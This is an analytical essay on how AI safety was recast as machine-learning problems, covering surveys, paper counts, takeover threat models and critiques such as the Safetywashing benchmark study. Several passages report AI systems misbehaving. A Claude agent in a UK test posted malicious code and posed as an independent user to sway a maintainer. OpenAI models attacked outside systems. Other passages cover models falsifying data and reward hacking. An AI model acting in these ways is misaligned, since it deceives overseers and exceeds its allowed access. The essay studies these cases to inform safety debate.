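Alex Turner, who had proved the theorems on power-seeking, made a broader accusation about language in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), writing that much of the case for accident risk from AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". The essay builds on an old memo that warned programmers against calling part of a program UNDERSTAND. If they named it G0034 instead, they would have to show that it understood something.

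Turner's list of suspect words includes "reward", "optimal", "agent", "power-seeking" and even "training". "Reward" suggests something the machine wants, but a machine trained with a reward function need not want reward. The sentence "reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward" is fairly harmless as a description of the algorithm, but it becomes a bold prediction when read as a claim about the trained agent's motives. Turner estimated having wasted about 3,000 working hours on such confusions.

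The commenters mostly agreed that the words were suggestive, but one said this was hardly evidence that the case for accident risk depends on them. Turner and this commenter discussed Ajeya Cotra's argument that training could produce an AI that seeks reward and eventually takes over. Turner said that without the word "reward", it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about the AI's long-term goals. The commenter disagreed, saying that anyone could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold, which is in effect Shackel's check.

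Turner is right that the word can't justify the guess that training makes models care about their graders. But experiments can test that guess without relying on the word, and the results so far are mixed.

Other commenters thought Turner was criticising the wrong thing. One wanted people to criticise bad arguments instead of words, since someone who says "expectation" usually means a weighted average, not a conscious mind's anticipation. Another admitted that only a handful of people understood the arguments well enough to avoid being misled by the names, but objected that listing everyone else's mistakes discredits that handful too. This commenter wrote that a field's success depends more on its best work than on its average work.

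Even if Turner is entirely right, the fault is confusion rather than a motte-and-bailey. Turner describes people, including Turner, who misled themselves, and someone who sincerely mixes up two claims isn't retreating from one to the other.

### Whether to say "extinction"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by some of the field's leading experts, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement refers to extinction, its signatories could not later claim to have meant only smaller harms such as car crashes. But it doesn't specify whether a rogue machine or a human would cause the extinction, which left room for the switch that Sridhar complained about.

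The stronger wording also lost possible supporters. Blake Richards, one of the Montreal researchers, said he would have supported the statement if it had called extinction something researchers need to consider. He feared that politicians, who remember only a few points from any discussion, would remember extinction and forget that biased models shouldn't decide who gets a mortgage.

The early evidence is against that fear. Häggström describes a study that found attention to AI ethics rising in 2023 after public warnings about existential risk, and an experiment in which people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics. He considers neither conclusive. Other events in 2023, including the release of GPT-4, could also explain the rise in attention.

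Some people who privately wanted AI development to stop chose to ask for less. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI start-up, and a co-author, in an essay signed Leahy and Gabe, set out the reasoning they had heard from members of the AI safety community, investors and politicians:

1. Stopping progress towards human-level AI would be good, but nobody can achieve it.
2. It is better to advocate something feasible.
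3. Stating extreme beliefs would make officials take the feasible proposals less seriously.
4. It is therefore best to speak tactically, without telling outright lies.

The essay's title is "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". An expert who makes only modest requests to officials isn't using a motte-and-bailey, because the officials never hear the bold claim. But an official who hears an expert ask for modest reporting rules may reasonably, and falsely, conclude that the expert thinks such rules would be enough. Officials also know that lobbyists ask for what they think they can get, so the request alone may not mislead them. The tactic is much harder to defend if an official asks what the expert expects to happen and gets the same modest answer.

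Nate Soares, lead author on the shutdown button paper, argued for plain speaking in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He wanted people, perhaps especially those working in AI policy, to say what they believed about the dangers "loudly and often". He reasoned that listeners pick up on social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as shameful, but if the speaker treats the danger as obvious and serious, they are more likely to take it seriously. Readers took him to mean that people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the message would be received badly.

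One respondent accepted the advice about confidence but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't. Another writer doubted that people who brief officials were holding back out of fear, but others found that doubt implausible. Nearly all of these views rest on personal experience. The pilot study by Gates and Burns doesn't settle the matter, because it measured which texts researchers liked, not which ones persuaded them. One reader of the study worried that gentler texts might persuade people but lead them to work on less relevant topics.

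By 2026 people were also arguing about how large a danger to describe. In January Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay warning about AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Some critics thought a takeover was more likely than Amodei did, and accused him of dismissing their view as "doomerism". They agreed that some people make sensational predictions, but said this was no reason to dismiss everyone who thinks the risk is very high. Amodei has complained that Anthropic's own warnings are called doomerism too.

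### What two authors of the 2016 paper now say

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, another author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation two months earlier. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge on Earth, as people are today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

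He also told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). His use of "accident" still fits the 2016 definition, which covered harm of any size, but he now puts the largest accident first.

He can also now use a test of an actual AI agent as his example instead of an imaginary robot. In the test, run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent posed as an independent user to argue that the code was reasonable.

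In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. These are his personal judgments, not the output of a model, but they are specific enough that he can't easily retreat from them to a claim about cleaning robots.

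Amodei has become more worried too, though he draws a different conclusion. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

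He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people much. He compared using the extra time to study their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This comparison is in tension with his 2016 case for experimenting on even weaker systems. He can reply that some early research was worthwhile even if a pause to do more of it was not.

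In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) linked to "Concrete Problems" as early work on AI's risks. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it, and that with the right choices the risks can become very small. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

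Christiano is less reassuring. When he joined OpenAI's board, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He told Patel that companies should pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The two men disagree, so a critic who treated them as one speaker might mistake the difference for a retreat from an alarming claim to a comfortable one.

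## What the recasting gained

In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside, partly for tactical reasons. Since then, AI safety has become far more respectable among machine learning researchers. Surveys and publication counts give a fair idea of how much has changed, but they are less useful for judging how much of the change is due to restating AI risk as machine learning problems.

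### What researchers tell surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading conferences and received 352 replies. Grace's team put nearly the same questions to new samples in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares all three years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues) reports a separate survey, run between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

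Each survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. Respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Year | Replies | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
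| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% (different definition) | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |

AI Impacts asked only a random part of each survey sample the question about priorities (167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023). Even so, the rise from 2016 to 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance.

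AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks, with examples ranging from formal verification to long-term existential risks, so someone who cared only about verification could ask for more safety research. Zhang and colleagues' definition was even closer to the restated problems and included making systems "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Only 3% of their respondents had never heard of AI safety.

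A survey question about a passage by Stuart Russell better measures support for the original argument. In the passage, Russell argues that a machine's goals may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. In 2016, 39% of respondents rated this problem above "moderately important". That share rose to 58% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and was 54% in 2023. The share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from about 8% in 2016 to 27% in 2022.

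Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not rise. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys. Opinion on the intelligence explosion argument also changed little, with 51% giving it at least an even chance of being broadly correct in 2016 and 54% in 2022. In 2023, 55% still thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

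In 2016 the typical researcher already put the chance of something like extinction at 5%, yet 63% of researchers thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems. By 2022 only 40% thought so. We would expect roughly this change if researchers had learned that there was work to do, and it didn't require them to become more pessimistic.

Some participants disliked the surveys. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Others suspected that worried people were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%.

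That last fact is less reassuring about the 5% figure itself, since people who have barely considered a question may not have a real estimate to give. In another survey, members of the public gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. The trends are more reliable than the 5% because the wording of the question stayed nearly the same over time.

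### Who knows the words

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from the safety literature.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

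The two terms that came out of the effort to reach machine learning researchers are better known than the two older ones, though scalable oversight is only slightly ahead of instrumental convergence. Experts don't know every term in their own field either. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses.

People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Those who knew the safety terms were less likely to believe that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who already worry may read more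 about the subject. The sample was small, about 10% of those emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in it came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

There is little newer evidence about researchers. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked before the event, put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average, but the views of people who choose to attend such an event are weak evidence of what researchers think.

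### Counting papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count posted on LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards.

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
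| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The safety category covers misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced models, while fairness, truthfulness and general reliability have their own categories. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. The model was given only titles and abstracts, and the count excludes workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears.

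The early figures probably undercount work on the restated problems. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but the count included only 105 safety papers of any kind in those three years. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples, so most of that work must have appeared elsewhere or fallen into another category.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts AI safety research much more broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The number per year roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research was growing too, and ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had also put the share at 2% for 2017 to 2022. The safety articles had been cited an average of 28 times each,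 compared with 16 for AI articles in general. ETO's *AI safety* credits American organisations with 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide.

According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, the estimate includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, but usually excludes research agendas and papers that mainly reframe a problem, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself would probably not count. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that people in the field disagree about whether widening the term beyond existential risk was good. Neither count shows how many of the papers address the original concern.

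The two counts are compatible. ETO covers all English-language AI research, while the LessWrong count covers three conferences where having a paper accepted can establish a researcher's career. Safety research has grown most at prestigious conferences like these.

### Publishing the original argument

Researchers can now also publish the original argument. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which Richard Ngo and colleagues first circulated in 2022, appeared at ICLR in 2024. It argues that highly capable models could learn to deceive their overseers and seek power. In 2025 ICML accepted "Gradual Disempowerment", a position paper whose authors include David Krueger. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, so that institutions no longer need to serve them.

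In May 2024 the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Its 25 authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Like the ICML paper, it is an argument about risk and policy rather than an experiment, and an editor can accept such a piece as worth debating without believing it. In 2014, though, the argument had trouble being accepted in machine learning even as worth debating.

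Official language has also changed. The 2015 open letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls", but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "Loss-of-control risk assessment" among its research topics, next to ordinary system testing. In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes extinction as a question that has moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate".

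### What caused the change

The restatement of AI risk as machine learning problems is one possible cause, along with the rise of language models, the public warnings by Hinton and Bengio, and money. The dates help to distinguish these possible causes.

AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey in August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ran the next in October 2023. Between the two surveys, Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about extinction, and two open letters about AI's dangers drew wide attention. Researchers noticed the technical progress and moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. But support for prioritising safety hardly changed, and the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey sampled more venues, but researchers from the original two conferences gave very similar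 answers to the rest. Nearly all of the rise in support came before ChatGPT and the warnings, so neither can explain it.

Earlier language models are harder to rule out as a cause of the rise. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and researchers knew about it long before the public took an interest. The 2019 survey came before GPT-3 and found the same level of support as in 2022. That would be strong evidence for the restatement if Zhang and colleagues had kept the 2016 definition, but they changed it. Researchers may have changed their views by 2019, or they may just have found the new definition easier to support, which would still be a success for the restatement, though a smaller one. New people were also entering the field quickly, so support could have risen without many individuals changing their minds.

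The publication counts favour a different cause. If restating the problems had been enough, accepted papers should have multiplied soon after 2016, but there were only nine in 2019, which is few even for such a narrow category. The share nearly tripled in 2024, the first year in which every paper at these conferences was submitted after the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023.

Those two causes came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate by timing, though the papers' topics help a little. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 286 papers, and safeguards account for 199. Capable language models gave researchers much more to test in both areas, and companies that sell the models need the results. The warnings were also partly an effect of the models. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the mild letter of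 2015 but didn't campaign about extinction until 2023, after the technology had become much more impressive.

Money probably mattered most at the start. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* traces five of the nine papers from 2019 to known safety organisations or funders, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers over the whole period, far more than any other charitable funder. The count misses perhaps a tenth of the ties to safety organisations and funders, but dedicated safety funding can't directly account for most of the recent growth. The count also doesn't measure the pull of well-paid jobs at AI companies. For the early years, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of money from that of the restatement, because Elon Musk's grants paid for work on the topics in the 2015 letter.

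The restatement therefore most plausibly explains the change in opinion before 2022, and language models the surge in papers after 2023. But the two causes are connected, because training on human preferences, which Christiano and Amodei helped to develop as a way to supervise machines, became a core part of how OpenAI made ChatGPT.

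## What the recasting lost

Training on human preferences began as a way to supervise machines and became a way to make products. Some critics see this as typical of the field, whose aim they say was diluted as it spread to people who did not share the original concern. They disagree about whether the field lost sight of the problem of controlling a superintelligence or of the companies, workers and bystanders around any real machine.

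### Choosing problems that look solvable

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, made the charge in its harshest form. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He wrote that almost everyone in AI safety was there to tackle problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper". A billion dollars, he thought, would buy mostly noise. His argument runs like this:

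1. Researchers need papers and funding, so they prefer problems on which they can show results.
2. The problems that would make a superintelligence deadly are too hard to give such results.
3. The field can't tell real progress from apparent progress, so nothing pushes researchers back towards the hard problems.
4. More researchers therefore means more papers, but hardly less danger.

The people who restated AI risk for machine learning researchers would accept the first premise, since they were relying on it. The second depends on whether the hard problems show up in weak systems. In the May 2025 revision of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that many won't. He says a machine has to be fairly clever before it behaves well just to deceive its programmers. If deception appears about midway through the problems, half of them appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce the later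 ones early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict them all, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that also worked on the more capable systems. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that deception appears midway. But models have already falsified data in tests, so if his guess is right, many of the problems are still to come.

The revised essay repeats the 2022 charge almost word for word, but says that researchers who tried something harder would be "likely to fail" rather than that they would fail. It also criticizes AI developers for taking less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge. Steinhardt used the same comparison in 2015 to win over machine learning researchers.

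Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explained his pessimism differently. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) wrote that he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the central part of the technical problem, which is how to aim a very capable machine at any goal at all. He denied that his pessimism came from the problem being extraordinarily hard. If he is right, more people should work on it, but moving researchers onto such problems may achieve little if Yudkowsky is right that they are out of reach.

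In a follow-up that July, Soares asked whether other researchers' plans would each survive a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour doesn't. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to reproduce, but humans went on to invent birth control. One plan was to train machines to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answered that nobody knows how to keep such a machine pursuing even something as well defined as diamond, and that truth is much harder to define.

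Most of these exchanges are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and Soares warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. The one with Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked on shutdown, is real. Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman were training image classifiers on faces whose expression always matched the word written on them. If a classifier was later shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, it was supposed to flag the ambiguity to a person. Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, perhaps temporarily, and that the subject now needed experiments. Soares thought the technique was worth having but saw little connection between it and the problem posed by a machine past the left turn. His editor, Rob Bensinger, said the two problems were as different as building a safe elevator and a safe bridge.

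Soares believed that most newcomers were missing the hard problems or studying some quirk of current models and calling it "alignment". He gave no count to support this impression, and he admitted he was slightly and pleasantly surprised by how many research directions were relevant to the hard problems.

The best reply came from Paul Christiano, who accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people have to get alignment right the first time failure would be fatal. He complained that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then, which doesn't follow. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, added that alignment methods had usually kept working as models became more capable, which is a reason to expect them to keep working as long as future AI is built in roughly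 the same way.

Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, tried to be fair to two approaches to AI risk, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. The Engineering approach starts from problems with existing systems, such as Facebook's recommendations. The Philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and uses thought experiments such as the paperclip machine. To an engineer, a self-driving car that fails in unfamiliar conditions is an important example of poor robustness. A philosopher may expect more data to fix the car, and worry instead about situations where people can't supply the right answers even in principle.

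Steinhardt came from the Engineering side but thought that side's own evidence supported taking thought experiments seriously. Machine learning systems had repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so some future failures will be absent from every current system and may arrive too quickly for anyone to wait for them before responding. He still thought well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about later ones.

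Results since 2016 support him on both points. Reward hacking in a boat race foreshadowed reward hacking in language models, and learning from comparisons worked for training chatbots as well as for teaching backflips. But no experiment on a boat-racing agent could have shown how a model behaves when it reasons about its grader.

The hard problem can also be both neglected and a machine learning problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts that current methods rely on human supervision, that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, and that the effort to solve this was nowhere near adequate. It cites an estimate of only 300 full-time technical safety researchers. But it says that the problem is solvable and that researchers can study it properly as models improve.

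### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Soares also suspected that some people were doing ordinary work to make models more capable under "a thin veneer of alignment research". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to measure this. They use the term to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, so the criticism came from people who shared the original concern.

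Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescale the tests so that they all have the same average and spread.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one capability score, weighted to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) For 26 chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation.
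3. Rank the models by capability, rank them again by their results on a safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings.

For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

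Tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little beyond general ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in work on scalable supervision | 88.8% |
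| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

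About half of the safety benchmarks tested in *Safetywashing* largely measured general ability. One was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had helped to create. A company could train a bigger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and call the improvement progress on safety, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues blame this mislabeling on public relations, grant applications and the habit of counting whatever a famous safety researcher does as safety research.

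The result can depend on the choice of formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy. If one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at 20.1%.

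These figures support a narrower conclusion than the word "safetywashing" suggests. Truthfulness is still worth having if it improves along with ability, and the correlation is only a reason for safety researchers to work on something else. A high correlation also does not make every experiment on a benchmark capability research. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, used mathematics problems to compare methods of supervision on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in early work on robustness.

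A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark useful either. Resistance to tiny changes in images, which critics had called a toy problem, had a correlation of −41.8%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency and hidden backdoors.

Later tests show that researchers can separate safety from ability. In the 2026 office tasks, models of similar ability caused very different amounts of collateral damage.

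### The people around the machine

Other critics think the restatement drew attention away from how real systems fail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with actual cases, all fairly old.

For safe exploration, they chose cars that companies were testing on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did, and American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot had a fatal crash in Florida because it couldn't tell the white side of a truck from the sky. Theorems on shutdown are about machines that resist interruption, but Autopilot would have let the driver take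 over at once. The driver relied on it too much and did nothing.

Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as harm that the designer didn't intend. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a company may know about the harm and accept it. Netflix exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. Raji and Dobbe also wanted to count harm done while building a system, such as harm to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

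Their example for scalable supervision was a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. The project ended without any doctor trusting it enough to use on patients. (Raji and Dobbe partly blame its failure to adapt to a drug breakthrough in 2018, but the article they cite for the project's end is from 2017.)

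A defender of the 2016 paper can answer that it was about faults in design and never claimed they were the only cause of accidents. Better software would have saved the woman in Tempe, but so would a manager who checked on the operators. Such failures of supervision matter for catastrophic risks too. OpenAI, for example, noticed its models' misuse of an internal system in 2026 only when the system crashed.

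Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, has since brought a similar charge against the International AI Safety Report.

### Alignment as product development

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a similar complaint about commercial incentives. It argues that alignment research often becomes "product development in disguise", because the companies with the strongest models have to sell them and training on human preferences teaches a model to give answers that customers like. This training may make a chatbot sound good without changing its underlying tendencies. For example, when the essayist asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both called her Mei and made her shy and studious.

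That is only an anecdote, but Anthropic's 2025 reward-hacking experiment later provided better evidence, since training on human feedback fixed the model's behavior in conversation but not in complex tasks. Still, a method's commercial value explains why it spread without showing how well it works. According to the essay, alignment research may help with concrete harms, and a company could both sell a product and prevent a catastrophe, but companies probably won't do both, given their incentives.

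The essay is less convincing when it says that every catastrophe scenario requires people to hand over responsibility to an algorithm. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked outside systems that nobody had decided to let them access, although people had given them the means to act on computers.

### The broad field as the real one

Unlike these critics, who all think AI safety has strayed from something, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field was always broad and that the mistake is to treat existential risk as its centre. As part of their evidence that discussion has narrowed in this way, they cite Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field's "epistemic community", the people who produce and share its knowledge. They worry that this narrow picture excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt the extreme scenarios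 resist safety measures altogether.

Their evidence is a systematic review. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers up to 1 November 2023. They added 117 more by following the citations of 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

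Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the second largest with lack of monitoring. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on corrigibility and on agents that tamper with their rewards, as well as the few directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that existential risk is one legitimate part of it.

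The method favours this result, since a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. The review mostly leaves out preprints, company research and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the work on existential risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. It also predates the surge of safety papers at machine learning conferences. The review does show that a large body of careful work exists under a broad definition of safety, but counting papers can't determine what the field's purpose should be.

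### Which charges fit together

Yudkowsky could accept the review's main finding, because he would expect most published papers to deal with noisy data rather than superintelligence. He disagrees with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh about whether that focus is a failure.

Most of the other charges are compatible. Researchers could choose easy problems, measure general ability by mistake and ignore the managers at Uber, all at once. The commercial charge helps explain the one about benchmarks, since customers prefer more capable models. The critics disagree mainly about method. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research and want to replace it with measurement, while Raji and Dobbe want to learn from real cases. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive failures can't be measured until it is too late. Yet Ren and colleagues also advise researchers to work on flaws that will remain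 in more capable models, and choosing those flaws takes some theory about machines that don't exist yet.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

In 2026 some researchers began to say that the alignment problem was mostly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

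They argue in part that training on human writing gives models a good understanding of human values, which researchers in 2019 doubted they could teach. Progress has also come in small steps, so developers can fail, learn and try again. Researchers now deliberately create misaligned models to study, which is more or less the early rehearsal that Yudkowsky thought very difficult. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said basic methods of scalable supervision had worked better than he expected.

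The point about values does little to answer the charge that researchers chose the easy problems. Soares had complained in 2022 about people who decide that alignment is easy because a language model learns to answer moral questions as readily as it learns to explain jokes. Nothing in his view implied that a model would fail to learn this. Bostrom's machine also understood what people wanted. In the figures from *Safetywashing*, more able models knew more about ethics but also flattered more, so a model can understand ethics better and still behave worse.

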